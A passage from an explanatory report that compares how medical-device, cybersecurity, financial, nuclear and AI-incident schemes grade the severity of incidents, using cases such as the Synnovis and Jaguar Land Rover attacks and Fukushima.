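People can grade an event incorrectly even when the categories are clear. The FDA keeps device reports in a database called MAUDE, where the person reporting an event labels it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires the death label if the device may have contributed to a death or if the cause of death is unknown.

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) used language-processing software to search for reports that described a patient's death but were filed under another category. About 17% of the events in which a patient died were filed this way, according to a summary by PSNet, a US government patient safety site. An earlier study of MitraClip, an implant that repairs leaking heart valves, found that reporters had filed 97 of 392 deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions.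 According to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*, that study's researchers found deaths described with words such as "expired" and "passed away".

Some of these labels may be right, because a patient with an implant can die of something else. In response to the 2021 study, an FDA spokesperson said that the word "death" in a report does not automatically make it a death report, according to ICIJ, an investigative journalism group. But the rule still requires the death label when the cause is unknown.

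If the 17% figure also held for the 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, about 2,800 deaths would be filed under categories other than death, or roughly one in every 1,600 reports in those categories. Triage staff could not find them by reading a sample, but they could search the text of every report for signs of a death.

Reporters also make the opposite mistake. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a study of devices such as heating pads, found that records labelled as deaths ranged from consumer calls to allegations about house fires. The study recommends keeping a report's label separate from any judgement that the device contributed to the death. A triage form could do this with one field for whether someone died and another for how strong the death's link to the AI system is.

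### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had filed those 4.4 million reports within the 30-day deadline. Companies filed 13.6% of them late, and more than two-thirds of the late reports came over six months after the company learned of the event. Late reports and those with missing or invalid dates made up nearly 30% of the total (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

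Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. A regulator could remove much of the backlog by pursuing a few companies, but until it did, any trend analysis of those 13 devices would be badly out of date. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) reported that an editorial published with the study called for active surveillance based on data from routine care, so that regulators would not have to wait for companies to report.

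### Devices that use AI

Labels are also unreliable for devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that 91% of MAUDE reports on such devices were labelled as malfunctions and only two (0.21%) as deaths. According to both death reports, which concerned the same blood glucose monitor, the death was unrelated to the device. Sorting by label would therefore have wrongly put these two reports first.

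The rules also define a malfunction narrowly, as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If an AI tool is labelled as detecting 90% of tumours, and it does, the 10% it misses are arguably not malfunctions. A miss that may have contributed to a serious injury is still reportable, but a doctor first has to discover the tumour and connect it with the earlier scan.

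Trend reporting could catch a tool that performs worse than promised. The Commission's examples include a laboratory test whose sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is lower in use than the figure in its technical file. The manufacturer could discover this only by checking the results of many patients, most of whom would never have known that anything was wrong.

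## How do cyber schemes weigh money, disruption and safety?

Medical device regulators grade injuries and don't count financial losses. Most cyber incidents cost money, expose data or stop a service without injuring anyone, and cybersecurity agencies have built their schemes around those losses. Attacks that do hurt people usually do so indirectly, by stopping a service such as a blood laboratory.

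CVSS, the best-known score in the field, rates software flaws rather than incidents. Its base score describes the worst case regardless of which system contains the flaw, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from the CVSS SIG, the group that maintains CVSS. A flaw in networking software therefore gets the same base score whether the software runs in an office printer or a hospital drug pump. Since version 4, suppliers have been able to record whether an attack using the flaw could injure people, but that entry does not change the score. A hospital can raise its own customised score to reflect the danger to patients, but a triage desk that sorted flaws by their published base scores would miss that danger.

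### The US scoring system

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) grades incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian federal agencies must notify CISA within an hour of their security team identifying an incident. They estimate anything they don't yet know, and CISA replies with a risk rating within another hour. This is triage in the strict sense, and few of the other schemes are as fast.

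CISA's analysts grade each incident in eight categories:

| Category | What it records |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | How badly the incident disrupted services, and whether they were critical |
| Information impact | What kind of data or system the victim lost |
| Recoverability | The time and resources needed to recover |
| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network the intruder got |
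| Observed activity | What the intruder was doing |
| Actor characterisation | What type of attacker was involved |
| Cross-sector dependency | A weighting for how much other sectors depend on the victim's |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's service stopped completely |

The victim reports the first four, and CISA works out the last three itself. Each possible answer has a score, and each category has a weight. Analysts multiply each score by the category's weight and add up the results, which gives a weighted average from 0 to 100, as the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, describes it. The average then determines a priority level:

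| Priority | What it means |
|---|---|
| Emergency | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or the lives of people in the US |
| Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
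| Medium | May affect any of these |
| Low | Unlikely to affect any of these |
| Baseline | Highly unlikely to affect any of these, or inconsequential |

At High, CISA suggests that the agency declare a "major incident", which the agency must then report to Congress within seven days.

Outsiders can follow this method but cannot reproduce an official score. US-CERT's public demonstration calculator, the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, describes its settings, including the weights, as "notional" and recommends that organisations substitute their own. Two organisations using NCISS could therefore give the same incident different scores.

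The priority levels mention lives and public safety, but none of the eight categories records whether anyone has been hurt. The closest is location, whose highest level covers systems that keep a site safe, such as fire suppression. If all eight categories had equal weights, location would add at most 12.5 points out of 100, even with an intruder in those systems. The potential impact category might reflect patients' dependence on a hospital, but it measures the national effect of losing the service, which may be small for one hospital.

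The gap is clearest in the recoverability grade, which can rank a data leak above a death. CISA gives the theft and public posting of sensitive data as its example of an incident from which recovery is impossible. If an attack shut down a hospital's computers for a day and a patient died as a result, the attack could still get the mildest recoverability grade, because staff restored the computers on time with the resources they had.

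### Britain's response categories

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses descriptions instead of a formula to sort incidents into six categories, from "national cyber emergency" (Category 1) down to "local incident" (Category 6). The NCSC and law enforcement, not the victim, choose the category, according to the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure*. In 2024, the NCSC received 1,957 reports of attacks and found that 430 incidents needed its support, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025).

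NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* defines a Category 1 incident as an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Deaths or economic damage alone are not enough. If an attacker killed a patient by tampering with a single drug pump, the attack would not fit the definition unless it also disrupted essential services or affected national security.

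The category also determines who leads the response. In Category 1, ministers lead it through COBR, the government's emergency committee. Category 2 covers attacks with a serious impact on central government, among other targets, according to CyberTalk (2018).

A confirmed death may make the difference between these two levels. The WannaCry attack of 2017 shut down several hospitals but was only a Category 2 incident because nobody died, according to IRM (2018), a security company. This is the company's explanation, not the NCSC's. If it is right, an attack could reach the higher level only after ministers have no emergency left to manage, because hospitals can take a year to link a death to an attack.

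### Britain's hurricane scale

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) grades the same kinds of attack for a different purpose. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* reported that the insurance industry set it up as an independent body so that insurers and their customers could agree on how large an event a policy covers. According to the same article, the CMC assesses an event only if the loss exceeds about £100 million, the event affects several organisations and enough data is available.

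Its grid has two axes, the total loss to the UK and the number of people affected. Analysts add up business interruption, the cost of responding and rebuilding computer systems, and losses among suppliers, among other items. They aim to publish within 30 days, so they leave out lawsuits and other delayed costs. A committee of experts reviews the estimate and chooses the category.

The CMC's results show how the grid works in practice:

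| Event | Estimated UK loss | Breadth | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit data theft, 2023 | Close to negligible | Over 2,000 organisations and 64 million people worldwide | Near the bottom |
| Synnovis, 2024 | £100 million to £1 billion | Under 0.1% of the UK population | 2 |
| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | £270 million to £440 million | Two retailers and associated parties | 2 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Over 5,000 organisations | 3 |

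NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) places the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in the band for losses of £1 billion to £5 billion. Category 5 covers losses above £5 billion. Computer Weekly puts Category 1 losses below £100 million, while SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* puts them at £100 million or more. If Computer Weekly is right, most Category 1 events would be too small for the CMC to assess.

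The CMC graded the attacks on the retailers M&S and Co-op as one event, partly because a single attacker claimed responsibility for both, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. That decision might matter a lot to an insurer, because two smaller events could be covered under different terms from one large one.

The breadth figures depend heavily on who counts as affected. In the UK, 0.1% of the population is just under 70,000 people, which is consistent with counting only patients whose hospital care was delayed by Synnovis's failure. But the attack also delayed blood tests at GP surgeries in six London boroughs, where well over a million people live. Counting all those residents would put the share above 1%.

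MOVEit raises the opposite problem, since the attackers took data on millions of people but caused almost no measurable loss to the UK economy. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the CMC's technical committee, thinks regulation has focused too much on data and too little on services. His example is the 2021 ransomware attack on the Irish health service, which disrupted care for months and stopped cancer surgery. The health service had to notify regulators only when the attackers released medical data. He argues that most people would rather lose their personal data than access to medical care.

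That is probably true, and it is also a reason not to use the CMC's scale to decide where to send help. The CMC models an attack on a hospital supplier by estimating the cost of delaying operations and clearing the backlog. A cancer patient whose operation comes too late therefore counts about as much as a patient whose knee replacement costs the same to reschedule. Responders need to distinguish between these patients, though insurers may not need to.

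### Numerical tests for banks

Most terms in these schemes, such as "severe" and "significant", leave the grader to decide what qualifies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, uses numbers where possible. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the tests for a "major" incident, which a firm must report.

The incident must affect critical services. These include systems that support critical or important functions and financial services that need authorisation, and any successful malicious break-in also counts. The incident is then major if either of these conditions holds:

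- an intruder has gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses
- the incident meets at least two of the six thresholds below

| Criterion | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients; over 100,000 clients; over 30% of financial counterparts; over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterpart important enough to affect the firm's objectives or the market |
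| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | Over 24 hours in total; over two hours of downtime for a system that supports critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data losses | Harm to the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
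| Cost | Over €100,000, actual or likely |

The break-in condition is a gate, because the firm does not have to show that anyone lost money or service. The Commission included it because an intrusion can have serious consequences that nobody sees at first.

Suppose a payment app fails for three hours at a bank with two million clients, and 150,000 of them cannot use it. Although that is only 7.5% of the clients, the incident exceeds the thresholds of 100,000 clients and two hours of downtime. Meeting those two thresholds makes it major, even if it cost almost nothing.

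Percentage thresholds can rank a small incident above a larger one. If the same failure affected 90,000 clients, the large bank would fall below both client thresholds. A bank with 5,000 clients would meet the percentage threshold if 600 of them (12%) lost access. If downtime were the only other threshold each incident met, only the small bank would have to report. The Commission wanted the thresholds to suit firms of every size, and added the 100,000 figure to catch failures at large ones. The thresholds make sense for finding firms in trouble, but they are a poor guide to how many people an outage has hurt.

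The cost threshold is low for a large bank. The costs counted include overtime, legal advice, compensation and lost revenue, and the firm may not subtract money it recovers. The rules have no grade above "major", so an outage that costs €150,000 gets the same label as one that costs €1 billion, and supervisors still have to decide which to deal with first.

No threshold covers injury or death, which makes sense for a law about financial firms. If a payment failure left people unable to buy medicine, the law would count them only as affected clients.

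### Adding small failures together

DORA also has a rule for clusters. Incidents that are too small to report individually become one major incident if they meet all three of these conditions:

- they have happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

Firms must check every month for repeated failures with the same cause, although the smallest firms are exempt. The Commission reasons that such failures can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

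Suppose a faulty update locks 6% of a bank's clients out of its app for half an hour in January and costs the bank €60,000. The same fault returns in April, locks out another 6% for half an hour and costs the same amount. Assuming no press coverage or repeated complaints, neither failure meets any threshold on its own. Together they cost €120,000 and affect 12% of clients, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

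The total depends on whether the fault hit different clients each time. If it hit the same 6% twice, the bank might still count 6%, and meeting the cost threshold alone would not be enough. The regulation does not explain how to count clients hit twice, and the same question would come up with an AI system that keeps failing the same users.

Under trend reporting for medical devices, a manufacturer can notice a rise in incidents before it knows the cause, but a bank has to recognise a shared cause before it can add its incidents together. A bank also sees only its own failures. If a faulty AI model caused one minor failure at each of 50 banks, no bank would have two incidents to combine, and someone with access to all the reports would have to connect them.

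DORA separately grades the potential severity of cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident. A threat is significant if it could affect critical functions or other firms, is highly likely to materialise, and could meet the test for critical services, clients or geography. Firms can choose whether to report such threats.

### Death and money as alternative triggers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets numerical tests under NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity directive, for some digital businesses, including cloud and data centre companies, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Several AI developers sell their models through such cloud services, so these tests are more relevant to AI incidents than the tests for banks.

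An incident is significant, and the company must report it, if it meets one or more of a list of criteria. The European Commission includes these among them:

- a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of trade secrets
- a person's death
- considerable damage to a person's health

Each applies if the incident "has caused or is capable of causing" the harm. The regulation therefore treats a possible death as sufficient by itself, which neither NCISS-style averaging nor DORA's thresholds do.

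For a company with €2 million in turnover, the financial limit is only €100,000. A loss of that size gets the same label as a death, and a reader cannot tell from the label which occurred. "Capable of causing" is also very broad. A cloud company that hosts hospital records could argue that a short outage would never have killed anyone, while a cautious regulator could argue that almost any outage might. HSE's matrix has the same problem.

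### Jaguar Land Rover and Synnovis

After a cyber attack, Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 and did not expect to recover fully until January 2026, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion, from a model with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, as Wells (2025) reported. The company bore more than half of the cost, and suppliers and dealers bore much of the rest.

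The attack on Synnovis began on 3 June 2024. It affected hospitals, district nursing and GP surgeries across south-east London, according to NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack*. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* reported that the two worst-hit hospital trusts postponed 1,710 planned procedures as well as outpatient appointments. Other laboratories helped with hospital tests for about three months. The CMC estimated the cost at £100 million to £1 billion.

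King's College Hospital's investigation listed the delayed blood test as one of "a number of contributing factors" in the patient's death. Synnovis's chief executive acknowledged the finding, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*. heise online's *England* goes further than the hospital did and calls the death "directly attributable" to the delay, which would make it a serious incident under NHS criteria. The hospital did not publish the other factors or how much each one mattered, so a grader should record the attack as contributing to the death, not as its sole cause.

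Only the CMC's grades in this table are official, and its grade for Synnovis comes from a trial. The other entries are illustrative. They apply each scheme's published wording to the facts above, even though neither victim is a financial firm or one of the digital businesses that the EU rules cover.

| Scheme | Jaguar Land Rover | Synnovis |
|---|---|---|
| CMC (official) | Category 3 | Category 2 |
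| NCSC (illustrative) | Below Category 1 | Arguably Category 1, once the hospital had linked the death |
| NCISS (illustrative, from the priority descriptions) | Severe | Severe or Emergency |
| DORA tests (illustrative) | Major | Major |
| Regulation 2024/2690 (illustrative) | Significant, because of money | Significant, because of the death |

The CMC ranks the Jaguar Land Rover attack above the Synnovis attack, and more deaths at the hospitals would hardly have changed that. Even if all 170 patients harmed by the Synnovis attack had died, the share of the population affected would have been the same, and the loss would still have needed to pass £1 billion to reach Jaguar Land Rover's band. That order suits the CMC's purpose, but it would be wrong for a health ministry using the scale to allocate emergency help.

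The NCSC's definitions probably reverse the order. Car production is not an essential service in the usual sense, so the attack on Jaguar Land Rover fails the first part of the Category 1 test, however much it cost. Blood testing is essential, and the disruption lasted for months. Officials could still argue that a failure in one part of London is not a national emergency. They also knew of no deaths on the first day, so the case for Category 1 was much weaker when ministers could still have acted.

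NCISS does not clearly rank one attack above the other. Both made critical systems unavailable and took a long time to fix, so they would get similar scores for disruption and recovery. Any difference would come mainly from CISA's judgements about dependency and national impact, and from weights that outsiders cannot see. The priority descriptions don't separate the attacks either, since "Severe" covers a significant impact on either public health or economic security.

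Both attacks easily pass the EU tests for whether a company must report an incident. Regulation 2024/2690 has separate criteria for this, but its label doesn't show which one an incident met. On the first morning, an official could already see that a hospital's loss of blood tests could cause a death and that an idle assembly line almost certainly could not. If the reporting form recorded which criterion was met, an official with one free team could have sent it to Synnovis without waiting a year for the hospital's findings.

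## Should public attention raise an incident's grade?

The Cyber Monitoring Centre did not count publicity when it graded the attacks on Synnovis and Jaguar Land Rover, though both made national news. Other schemes do count it. In one of the ICAO matrices described earlier, sustained hostile coverage in the international media is at the same level as multiple deaths.

Public attention can cause harm, point to other harm, or put pressure on the people responding to an incident. Suppose an AI system at a flood agency sends a false evacuation order to 200,000 phones. Some people crash their cars as they flee, and for months afterwards others ignore real warnings, so the attention itself has caused harm. When the story breaks, residents of another town tell reporters that they got no warning before a real flood the previous winter, which is a clue to a harm nobody had measured. Meanwhile, ministers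 and journalists keep phoning the agency, whose staff have to answer them while repairing the system, and would have to even if the false order had hurt nobody.

The crash injuries should count toward the grade as injuries, and the missed flood warning may deserve its own grade once someone has checked it. The phone calls are a reason to bring in more press officers, but they do not make the incident worse. A scheme based only on whether the media covered an incident would treat all three the same.

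### Where schemes count attention

Under the European Commission's rules for DORA, an EU law for financial firms, an incident meets the reputation threshold if it "has been reflected in the media". Firms must also consider how visible the incident has become or is likely to become, but the rules set no minimum audience, so one article in a local paper appears to be enough. Coverage alone cannot make an incident major, because the incident must also meet a second threshold.

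Press coverage can still decide whether an incident counts as major. Suppose the payment apps of two small banks fail for three hours overnight. Each failure affects 2% of clients, costs €40,000 and draws no repeated complaints, so both banks meet only the downtime threshold. If a local reporter writes about one of them, that bank must report a major incident and the other need not, although their customers lost the same service. The rule may also penalise banks that promptly tell customers about a failure, since they are more likely to attract press coverage.

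Publicity matters more in banking than in most fields because depositors who read that a bank's systems have failed may move their money. Enough withdrawals can make the bank collapse, even if its engineers have already fixed the fault. Supervisors need to hear about a run quickly, but the withdrawals would be better evidence of one than the news coverage.

The US cyber severity levels mention "public confidence" only at High and below. Read literally, they would let a loss of confidence raise an incident to High but no further. That cap seems sensible, but it is less clear how analysts would apply the criterion, because none of the eight categories they score measures confidence.

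Treating every loss of confidence as a harm is also a mistake. People are better off when they stop trusting an unsafe system. An agency that hid a failure would keep the public's confidence, so on this criterion alone the hidden failure would be graded as less severe than one the agency admitted.

China's rules have the most precise numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in September 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) includes an English translation. One criterion covers attackers who tamper with a government website, a major news site or a large online platform and use it to spread "illegal and harmful information". The grade depends partly on how far the material spreads. The table sets the view and share counts beside two other criteria, any one of which would generally be enough for the same level:

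| Level | Views or clicks | Shares on social platforms | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 1 million | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 million yuan |
| Major | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Relatively large | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 5 million yuan |

These counts record how many times people saw or shared the attackers' material, which is closer to breadth than to salience. They don't measure publicity, since ten million people could read news stories about the attack without adding to the view count.

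View counts suit triage because a website can usually supply them at once, and Chinese operators have between one and four hours to report. But they are a crude measure, because they record views rather than viewers, and an attacker could inflate the grade with automated clicks. At every level, one view counts for as much as the leak of 100 people's personal data. View counts also don't reflect what the material could make people do, so a false evacuation order and an illegal gambling advert would reach the same level at the same number of views, unless officials used the rules' general criteria to tell them apart.

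### A scale made for the public

INES, the nuclear event scale, exists to inform the public, but public attention cannot raise an event's rating. Countries began asking for such a scale after nuclear accidents in the 1980s attracted international coverage, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). Its designers had earthquake scales in mind and gave each level a plain name, from "anomaly" at Level 1 to "major accident" at Level 7. Officials rate an event separately in each of the scale's three areas and use the highest result, regardless of news coverage or the size of the emergency response.

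Public interest can affect who hears about an event without changing its rating. The IAEA asks countries to notify each other, within 24 hours if possible, of any event at Level 2 or above and of any event that attracts international public interest. A harmless fault that alarms a neighbouring country can therefore lead to an international notice and still be rated Level 0.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant showed how hard it is to use even a well-designed public scale during an emergency. An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut the plant's power, and within hours its instruments had failed too. IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) sets out the ratings that were possible in the first days:

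| What INES assesses | What officials knew | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of protection | Cooling had failed | 3 |
| Radiological barriers | Nobody knew whether the fuel had melted | 0 to 5 |
| People and the environment | Nobody knew the size of the release | 0 to 7 |

Because the highest rating counts, the accident could have been rated anywhere from Level 3 to Level 7. Each INES level is about ten times as severe as the one below it, so a Level 7 accident is roughly 10,000 times as severe as a Level 3 incident.

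Japan at one stage rated three of the reactors separately at Level 5, the highest rating that core damage can justify without a large release. On 12 April it replaced those ratings with a single provisional Level 7, according to UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011). Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) reported that new data on the amount of radiation released, not conditions at the plant, had prompted the change. Anyone who knew that each level is ten times as severe as the one below might have concluded that the accident had become a hundred times worse.

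The American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* argues that Japan should have issued a higher rating a week or two sooner, and that the delay heightened fears that the accident was getting worse. But officials must keep revising early ratings, and the IAEA warns that frequent changes can make it look as though nobody understands the situation. It suggests giving a minimum, such as "at least Level 3", and raising it to "at least Level 5" once officials know that a core has melted. A minimum remains true if the accident turns out to be worse, but it may falsely reassure people who hear only the number.

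The new rating also gave Fukushima the same level as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, although Japan's announcement, METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), put the release at about 10% of Chernobyl's. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference in release would separate two accidents by about one level. But Level 7 is the highest, and under the definition the IAEA quoted at the time, it covers every release above "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity.

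The shared level also hides differences in how the accidents affected people. The IAEA bases Levels 6 and 7 only on the amount of radioactive material released, because the effects on people depend on the wind, how many people live nearby and how well the authorities protect them. If the rating depended on the doses people received, a successful evacuation would make a huge accident look small. A Level 7 rating therefore means that a very large amount of radioactive material has escaped, but the public can't learn from it how many people will fall ill or whether to leave home. The IAEA suggests that press officers answer with a plain "no" if asked whether Level 7 means a high chance of deaths from cancer.

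### Why some accidents alarm people more

Public alarm often bears little relation to the number of deaths. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two features that explain much of how people judge hazards. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. People want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread, while experts' judgements of risk follow expected annual deaths more closely.

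Slovic saw sense in the public's reaction. He argued that an accident has "signal value", meaning that it gives people information about what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system may look like a warning of worse to come. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, which killed nobody but brought heavy costs to the whole nuclear industry. INES rates the accident at Level 5, above an event in which radiation kills one person.

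A simple calculation shows why this can be rational. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its new AI triage tool has a serious design fault. A faulty tool would make a dangerous mistake in half of all months, and a sound one in 1% of months. If the tool makes such a mistake in its first month, the chance that it is faulty rises to about 85%. The same mistake by a tool with a good 20-year record would barely change the hospital's estimate. In both cases the estimate depends on the mistake and the tool's record, so more newspaper articles about the same mistake would not change it. A grader can therefore include the signal in potential severity without counting the coverage.

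In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain how public reaction to an event spreads. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on the news, and each can strengthen or weaken the sense of danger. The public response may lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new regulation, including for companies that had no part in the event. The same process can make people overlook a serious hazard. In a 1992 test of the framework on 128 hazard events, Ortwin Renn and colleagues found that the extent of people's exposure affected perceptions of risk more than deaths and injuries did.

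News coverage is a poor guide to how many people a hazard kills. Barbara Combs and Slovic compared two American newspapers with mortality statistics in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979). Diseases killed about 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases.

Coverage can also change who gets help. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. To have the same chance of appearing on American television news, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption. The US government was also less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how badly victims need food or shelter,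 so the coverage itself probably influenced officials, which is a reason to be cautious about using publicity in triage.

### Attention hidden in AI incident data

Attention also affects which AI incidents are recorded, before anyone assigns a grade. The OECD's monitor and the public AI Incident Database both draw on news reports, so an incident that no reporter covers will usually be missing from both. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms.

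A raw count of incidents also depends on how much people use AI, how often its use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report that harm. Suppose ten million people use a tool, one in 100,000 of them comes to harm, and reporters cover one in 20 of those cases. The database gains five entries. It would gain ten if any one of the number of users, the rate of harm or the share of cases covered doubled, so the count cannot show which of them changed.

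Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the incident databases only to set a minimum for the harm, and checks which grew faster. When exposure is rising, the trend is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. Two further categories cover falling exposure, and the analyst leaves the trend unclassified if the evidence is too weak.

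Their main example concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages either or fails to discourage it, whether or not the user is later injured.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
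| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Estimated total harm grew much more slowly than the nearly tenfold rise in OECD entries, and estimated harm per conversation fell, so the entries alone would exaggerate how much the problem had worsened. Victim counts based on news entries were even less stable. In the AI Incident Database, the assessed number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because of two general stories, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

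The researchers classify the trend as mitigating but give that classification only a 59% weight, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". Even this may be too confident. They estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by a harmful share derived from OpenAI's published figures. This method depends less on journalists, but the apparent improvement comes entirely from one company's measurements of its own products, which the researchers also applied to its competitors. OpenAI's figures came from "challenging" conversations, so the estimates may overstate the harm in ordinary ones.

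It also works poorly for harms that people cause on purpose. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so the researchers could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What attention can reveal and hide

The chatbot figures also provide the best argument for paying attention to the news. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that most of the high-profile suicides in which people allege a chatbot played a part involved teenagers. Their average combines users of all ages, so it could improve while chatbots became more dangerous for teenagers. The news stories and lawsuits draw attention to a group whose risk the average can hide. Coverage can also prompt other victims to come forward, which matters when no agency is collecting reports.

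Some victims can get public attention much more easily than others. A family with a lawyer and a painful story may reach a national newspaper. If faulty software underpays 30,000 people by $20 a month, they lose $7.2 million in a year, and many of them may never learn that software was involved. A scheme that gave points for coverage would raise the grade of the family's case but not that of the underpayment.

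Raising a grade for public attention would also count some harms twice. Reporters often cover an incident because someone has died, so a scheme that scores both the death and the coverage gives that death extra weight. A death that no reporter hears about would score lower, although the harm is the same. And if officials announce a high grade, they generate more coverage, which could then seem to justify the grade.

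Media coverage alone should not raise an incident's severity grade, but it is a reason to look for harm. If the attention itself harms people, that harm can count under the usual headings once someone has found it. For example, injuries in a panic can count as injuries, and money that customers lose in a bank run can count as a financial loss. INES lets public interest affect who is told about an event but not the event's rating, which is a better model than DORA's media test.

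Lost trust is the hardest case. If a frightening story leads patients to refuse an AI tool that finds tumours reliably, some of them may die of cancers the tool would have caught. A health agency could look for this harm by tracking how many patients refuse the tool and how many cancers doctors find late. Those figures would take months or years to collect, so graders could use them to correct a grade later but not to set it on the first day.

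## How do AI incident databases and risk studies grade harm?

News stories about AI incidents don't come with severity grades, so anyone who wants to compare the incidents has to add them. The fullest public set of grades covers the AI Incident Database, one of the two news-based collections discussed above. The scale used for those grades began as a list of harms without severity levels.

### From a list to a scale

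*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) suggests ten categories of harm. Hoffmann and Frase wrote the list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, where annotators had worked through about 100 incidents. Five of the categories are tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify: physical harm, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage and environmental damage. The other five are intangible: harmful content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy.

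Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress. Graders who disagree about whether a harm occurred are unlikely to agree on its severity.

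CSET's framework also separates harm that happened from harm that could have. If a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear, CSET's annotators record a near miss. If the junction is empty, they still record a potential harm, because the same fault could injure someone later. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and breadth to future work.

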